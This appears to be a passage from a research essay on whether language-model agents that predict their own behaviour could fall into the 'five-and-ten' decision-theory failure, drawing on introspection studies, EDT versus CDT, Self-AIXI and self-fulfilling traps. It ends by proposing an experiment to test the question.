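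The stated and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights were random, so they could not be guessed from common sense, and the original models' statements had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with them. After the models were trained further on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 means that the reports account for a little over half of the variation in the weights.

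This seems to conflict with the near-zero self-report results in *Strangers to Themselves*, but the tasks differ. Plunkett's models had just learned a few exact preferences from thousands of examples, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about habits formed throughout training. A model that learned to choose like Macbeth may also have learned to describe Macbeth's preferences without inspecting its own decisions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which looks for computation shared by a model's decision and its report of that decision.

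### When learning about itself changes the model

Training a model to predict itself changes the same network that produces its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how readily each one agreed with statements, then measured the behaviour again. All four became better at predicting themselves, but their behaviour also changed, about five times as much in Llama as in Gemma. As a result, Llama's predictions partly described its behaviour from before the training.

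Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A training record is accurate only if the model still behaves as recorded after learning from it. Gemma almost reached such a point in one round of training. The fixed points in the five-and-ten problem are a little different because the agent acts on the prediction, whereas the language model's behaviour shifts as a side effect of training.

A model's forecasts of its own behaviour can sometimes stay accurate when that behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. The correct answers used in training were based on the model's behaviour before training. The researchers also penalised changes in its other behaviour, which kept it close to the original but not identical. Where the old and new behaviour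 differed, the model's forecasts matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

Without the penalty, the model's behaviour moved further, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty draws on the computation behind its answer when it explains itself. A forecast that drew on that computation would follow the model's behaviour as it changed, while a tally of past choices would lag behind.

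### Capability and the distance from certainty

More capable models have not reliably predicted themselves better. On the tests that allowed a comparison, Blandfort and Pawar found that the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher in Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than in six smaller models. The margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest improvement. The stronger models sometimes predicted behaviour better from the exact questions when they could reason first, but their predictions about AI agents in general improved just as much.

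Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were better at predicting their success on programming problems, but found no such trend among the GPT and Llama models they tested. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Llama 3.3 70B predicted its own words best, ahead of several newer models. Binder and colleagues did find a difference at the lower end of ability, where GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour less than one percentage point better than another model trained to predict it.

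Size has a clearer effect on a model's sensitivity to its internal states. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested models on concepts that experimenters had added directly to the models' internal activity. Accuracy at comparing the strengths of these additions rose from about 85% in the smallest of three Gemma models to 95% in the largest. Noticing such an addition is very different from predicting a choice, though. Singh and colleagues found that four models often mistook an unusual prompt for an addition, which suggests that they detect only that something is odd.

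These figures are all far from the certainty that provability induction gives a logical inductor about a settled habit. A model that predicts its next word correctly 60% of the time, or whose forecasts of its habits correlate at 0.24 with the results, does not risk dividing by zero on those questions.

But the researchers chose questions whose answers are hard to guess. Naphade and colleagues picked tasks with very uncertain answers and kept only dilemmas on which other models disagreed. Blandfort and Pawar dropped any test on which a model behaved almost the same way every time, because a correlation can't be measured without variation. This removed many results from the strongest models, which misbehaved so rarely that a prediction of "never" would nearly always have been right. A model that always took the $10 would be just as easy to predict, and the same filter would exclude it.

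## Whether self-predicting language-model agents would fail the same way

A language model that always took the $5 would be easy to predict, and with training it could learn to predict itself. But an agent can foresee its choice and still choose well. A trained agent would fail in the way the five-and-ten problem describes only if four things were true of it:

1. It chooses by comparing what it expects from each action.
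2. Its forecast of its own action affects that comparison.
3. It has little evidence about the action it rarely takes, apart from its own record.
4. Acting on its estimates brings nothing that would correct them.

An agent that doesn't compare the options may take the $5 out of habit, but not because of a belief about the $10. If the agent's forecast of its own choice doesn't affect the comparison, a low estimate of the $10 is an ordinary mistake, like that of a diner who never returns to a good restaurant after one bad meal. Independent evidence about the $10 would keep the estimate accurate, and a chance to test the estimate would keep a bad one from lasting. Even if the agent compares the options, its forecast affects the comparison, and it has neither independent evidence nor a chance to test its estimate, something still has to push the estimate for the $10 below $5.

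### Estimates without division

The undefined ratio 0/0 is not much of a danger for a language model, but formal work on self-predicting agents usually has to exclude it by assumption. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent whose model of the environment also covers its own future actions. They require this model to give every action a probability above zero, and accept that it will then disagree with the agent's real policy, which is deterministic. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, make a similar assumption, which they call a grain of uncertainty. An agent satisfies it by giving some weight, however small, to the hypothesis that everything happens at random.

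A language model satisfies this condition without any special hypothesis, because the temperature formula gives every possible next word a probability above zero. It also doesn't need the ratio formula to predict what follows from taking the $10. A program can add "the agent takes the $10" to the model's input and read off its predictions for what comes next, however low a probability the model gave that sentence. In effect, the model has conditional credences like those of an agent with a Popper function, and in both cases the credences need not be sensible.

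### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show how such credences can go wrong. They imagine two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model must then choose a box without knowing where the prize is.

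The model opens box 1 at random. In every record where the expert opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model assigns probability 1 to finding it. The correct probability is one half. The prize's location influenced the expert's choice but not the model's, so the model is wrong to treat its own action as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's actions as interventions, which removes the link from the prize's location to the choice, as CDT does. Their argument is a calculation and doesn't depend on an experiment.

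In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, where s is a hidden fact such as the prize's location, the two theories compute the probability of an outcome e given an action a as follows:

EDT: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The formulas differ only in the last term. An EDT agent revises its beliefs about the hidden fact based on its own action, while a CDT agent does not.

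This error makes the model too optimistic about whichever box it opens, and opening the box corrects the error. But an agent in the five-and-ten problem is too pessimistic about the bill it doesn't take. The same error makes the model pessimistic about a rare action if that action was usually an accident or a blunder in the training data, since the model then treats it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

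### Four designs

Whether a language-model agent meets the conditions depends on how its designer turns predictions into actions.

| Design | Compares expected outcomes | Own forecast affects the choice | Little other evidence about the $10 | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples an action from the model | no | yes, the forecast is the choice | possible, but it makes no estimate | only if training stops or sampling never picks the $10 |
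| Compares options in writing | yes, if the text decides the action | if the text draws on past or expected choices | not for familiar payoffs | if it never tries the $10 |
| Conditions on a desired return | no | yes, through past frequencies | often, if it learns only from logs | if the log is fixed |
| Plans with a model that also predicts its acts | yes | yes, in most versions | depends on the training data | if it does not explore |

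The simplest agent samples its action from the model's predictions. If the model learned from an agent that took the $5 in 99.9% of cases, then at a temperature of 1 the new agent will take the $5 about 99.9% of the time, whatever the payoffs. It loses money by imitating the earlier agent, without estimating what the $10 is worth. It still takes the $10 about once in 1,000 choices, so a training method that reinforces actions with higher payoffs can reinforce that choice.

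An agent that writes out the value of each bill before choosing compares the bills. Its forecast of its own choice can still affect the result if it treats its usual choice as evidence of what the bills are worth.

Suppose the $10 bill may be counterfeit, and that the model learned from people who could tell. They always took the $5 when the $10 was counterfeit, and took the $10 in 99% of cases when it was genuine. The model can't tell. It starts with a credence of 1% that the bill is counterfeit, so it values the bill at $9.90. One day random sampling makes it take the $5, and it records this in its notes. The next day it reads the notes and asks itself whether the bill is genuine. If it treats its earlier choice like that of an informed person, its credence that the bill is counterfeit becomes

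(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50

It now values the $10 at about $4.97 and takes the $5, this time on purpose. When it reads about both choices on the third day, its credence rises to about 99%. Taking the $5 never shows whether the $10 is genuine, so the agent doesn't discover its mistake.

The result depends on the order of the reasoning. If the agent instead asked what to expect given that it takes the $10 today, it would reason that informed people never took a counterfeit and conclude that the bill is genuine. It would then take the $10 without being any better informed.

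Knowing why it acts as it does would also help an agent avoid the error, because a forecast of the action alone can mislead it. For example, an agent that knew it had taken the $5 because of random sampling would see that the choice carried no information about the bill.

**Conditioning on a return.** Some designers train a model on records of actions and their total reward, called the return. They then ask for a high return and let the model predict which action goes with it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a return is proportional to

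P(return | action) × P(action)

The second factor is the probability the model assigns to each action before taking the return into account. This can distort the choice even when the model predicts the payoff of each bill correctly. Suppose a log holds 10,000 choices. In ten of them the agent took the $10 and got $10. In the other 9,990 it took the $5, and in ten of those it also found a stray $5 on the table. The agent took the $5 in half of the 20 cases with a return of $10, so the model takes the $5 half the time when asked for that return. If the agent had taken the $10 only once, with the same ten lucky finds, the model would take the $5 in ten cases out of eleven.

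A more predictable habit therefore leads to worse choices here, although the model has no false belief about either bill. Ortega and colleagues' more general objection to this design is that picking a target return is itself an action, so conditioning on it can give the model false information about hidden facts. In their example, a model that conditions on winning the prize predicts that it will win whichever box it opens.

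The closest match to the five-and-ten agent is a planner that uses one model to predict both its surroundings and its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues study an idealised version in which each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including the agent. To evaluate an action, the agent updates on having taken it, which gives more weight to universes where it was likely to take that action. If it has only ever taken the $10 when a wire was loose, it considers a loose wire more likely when it evaluates taking the $10.

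Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps these beliefs separate. It learns about its own policy only from its actions and about its environment only from what it observes. As Wyeth and Hutter point out, this assumes that the agent and the environment are independent. So predicting its current action can't change the outcome Self-AIXI expects from that action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) accordingly describes it as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

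Self-AIXI's predictions of its *later* actions still matter, because it plans only one step ahead and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. Suppose it can pay $6 to enter a room containing the two bills, and knows what both are worth. Its self-model, based on old records, gives a 99.9% chance that it will take the $5. It therefore values entering at 0.999 × $5 + 0.001 × $10 − $6, or about −$1, and stays out. If it went in, it would compare the bills and take the $10, for a net gain of $4. A more accurate self-model would fix this, since the agent's only mistake is in predicting its own choice.

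### What the proofs cover

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI, which looks ahead without limit, but their proof needs extra assumptions, one of which seems to exclude cases like the room. This assumption is that trusting the self-model does not lose the agent much more reward after an unusual action than after a usual one. Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for a standard prior that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. They also prove that their own kind of agent can do without the assumption if it looks further and further ahead. In the room, looking two steps ahead is enough, because the agent then considers its best choice of bill rather than its predicted one.

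Their other theorems show that accurate self-prediction guarantees little. If the agent gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, including those about its own actions, but only for what it actually does and sees. They prove that for any environment and any deterministic behaviour, there are beliefs under which that behaviour looks best and all the agent's predictions about what will happen are correct.

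Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill has a credence of ε that it takes the $10 and gets nothing, and 1 − ε that it takes the $5 and gets $5. For every ε above zero, its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is $0. Meulemans and colleagues let ε shrink to zero and keep the limiting value as the agent's belief about the untaken action. The agent is then certain that it will take the $5, still expects $0 from the $10, and never sees evidence against that estimate. They call this a self-fulfilling trap, because the agent may treat any departure from its routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

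The same theorem holds for agents that leave themselves out of their model of the world. Such an agent can believe that departing from its routine *causes* disaster, and it will be equally stuck. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) had already proved something similar for AIXI's standard of intelligence. With a suitably chosen prior, "do nothing" scores within any chosen margin of the best possible policy. An agent can therefore fall into this kind of trap without predicting itself, though self-prediction is another way it can happen.

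All of these results prove that harmful beliefs exist, but they don't show how often learning produces them. The theorem of Meulemans and colleagues applies equally to an agent that always takes the $10.

Random exploration gives a stronger guarantee. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, study an agent that directly predicts the reward that will follow each action, without a model of its environment. Apart from epsilon-exploration, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. They prove that, with suitable settings, it ends up as close to optimal as the designer likes, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. The same method works for Self-AIXI once it explores, without the extra assumptions that Catt and colleagues needed. Kim and Lee also cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic agent can have a guarantee this strong in every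 environment. They tested a computable approximation, but the guarantee is for an ideal agent that no computer can run.

### Retraining on 10,000 choices

Suppose a company retrains an agent on a log of its last 10,000 choices, in which it took the $5 9,990 times and the $10 ten times. Training penalises the model by −ln p for each prediction, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If the model starts by giving each bill a 50% chance of being taken, its average penalty for predicting the action is 0.693 per choice. Once it learns the habit, this falls to 0.008. Suppose also that the $10 paid out all ten times, and that the model initially gave this a 50% chance. Learning that the $10 pays out reduces the average penalty by only 0.0007 per choice, because the agent took it so rarely. The training signal for learning the habit is therefore about 1,000 times as strong as that for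 learning what the $10 is worth.

Ten examples can still be enough. Taking the $10 is better than taking the $5 if the $10 pays out more than half the time. If it paid out exactly half the time, the chance of ten payouts in ten tries would be 1 in 1,024. So if the agent deliberately took the $10 ten times and got $10 each time, the log is strong evidence for taking it again.

The log is much less useful if the ten choices were accidents, as in the loose-wire case, where the $10 paid $1 on average and an EDT agent would leave it alone. CDT avoids treating the action as a sign of a loose wire, but it needs a number that the log doesn't contain. If x is the expected payoff from taking the $10 with the wire intact, and wires are loose in 0.1% of cases, the CDT estimate is

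0.001 × $1 + 0.999 × x

With the wire intact, the agent took the $5 every time. Neither the ten accidents nor the 9,990 ordinary choices reveal x, and more records of the same kind wouldn't either. Ortega and colleagues make the related point that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention without knowing what causes what. A log of actions and payoffs without the reasons for the actions doesn't provide that knowledge.

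Pretraining on human text can supply a value for x. The text contains many accounts of people spending $10 bills, and none depends on what this agent usually does. If the model takes x to be $10, the estimate is about $9.99 and the agent should take the bill.

Human text helps less with choices that few people have written about. Suppose the agent orders machine parts and has used supplier A 9,990 times and supplier B ten times, and it used B only when A's website was down and every order was running late. The agent can't learn from books how quickly B delivers on an ordinary day. Human text may even make its estimate worse, because a person who avoids a supplier 999 times in 1,000 usually has a reason. A model that has learned this may conclude from its own record that B must be bad, even though it chose A only out of habit.

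### How likely the failure is

As the supplier example shows, the failure is most plausible when an agent makes narrow, repeated decisions with private payoffs and its owners retrain it on its own logs. Meulemans and colleagues note that language models, like their idealised agents, predict actions and observations together. Such models readily supply conditional probabilities but do not easily allow interventions, so an agent built on one will tend to treat its own actions as evidence unless a designer prevents it. Its owners may also set a low temperature to make it reliable, which removes the occasional random choice that could reveal a mistake. Better self-prediction would also make the mistake harder to notice.

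One reason to doubt that self-predicting language-model agents would fail the same way is that a language model already knows the payoffs of everyday choices, including the one between the two bills. Meulemans and colleagues recount a result that Kalai and Lehrer proved in the 1990s about repeated games in which every player sees every move. If players know their own rewards, untested beliefs do much less harm, and the players behave almost as if each were responding correctly to the others. The result fails when players also have to learn their rewards.

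Mistaking actions for evidence is also avoidable. The error disappears when the model can see what the original chooser saw, and Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often include this. They also show that a model can learn to treat its actions as interventions if training uses a different error signal for them. Many agents work alongside people or other agents who sometimes use supplier B and whose experience provides the missing evidence about it.

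It is also uncertain how far the proofs apply to trained models. The idealised agents update by exact Bayesian inference over one unbroken history, whereas language models learn by gradual adjustment on batches of text. Meulemans and colleagues regard getting language models to approximate the ideal reliably as an open problem. A trained model might escape a trap that a perfect Bayesian would stay in, or make mistakes of its own.

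A language-model agent seems unlikely to leave $10 on the table because it predicted that it would. Some agents will quite likely keep using supplier A out of habit, with a poor estimate of B. Experiments would have to show how much self-prediction adds to that ordinary failure. Those by Binder, by Blandfort and Pawar, and by their colleagues did not test whether predicting its own choices better makes a model choose worse between options whose payoffs it knows equally well.

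### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would vary how well a model predicts itself and keep its knowledge of the payoffs the same. Researchers could invent two suppliers, so that pretraining says nothing about them, and give several copies of one model the same short file of evidence that B is better. They would also train every copy into the habit of using A. The copies would then get different further training:

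- One group learns to predict its own choices from correct examples.
- A second group gets the same questions with shuffled answers, so its forecasts stay poor.
- A third group learns to predict the choices of a different model, which controls for the effect of reading about habits in general.

This training would include nothing about what the suppliers deliver. Before the main test, the researchers would ask every copy to estimate B's delivery time from the file alone, and would continue only if the groups' estimates agreed. The payoffs must not depend on the forecast. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* has an example of a task to avoid, in which one option pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew its choice would have a reason to switch, so better self-prediction could change its behaviour without any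 mistake about B.

In the main test, each copy compares the suppliers in writing and chooses one. It then answers two questions: what would happen if it chose B, and what would happen if a coin toss assigned the order to B. The coin carries no information about the agent, so a model that understands this should give the same answer to both. If it expects worse results when it chooses B itself, it is treating its own choice as evidence that B will turn out worse.

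If self-prediction causes a five-and-ten failure, the group with accurate forecasts should show a larger gap between the two answers and choose B less often. If this group chooses A more often but its estimates for B do not change, training has only strengthened a habit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in how often a group chooses B, the researchers would need about 700 independent choices per group. They would also need several training runs, since one run can go wrong for unrelated reasons.

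A final stage would assign some orders to B at random and show the agent the results. A copy that had undervalued B for lack of evidence should then switch to it. If it kept using A after seeing that B was faster, the cause would have to be something other than an untested belief.
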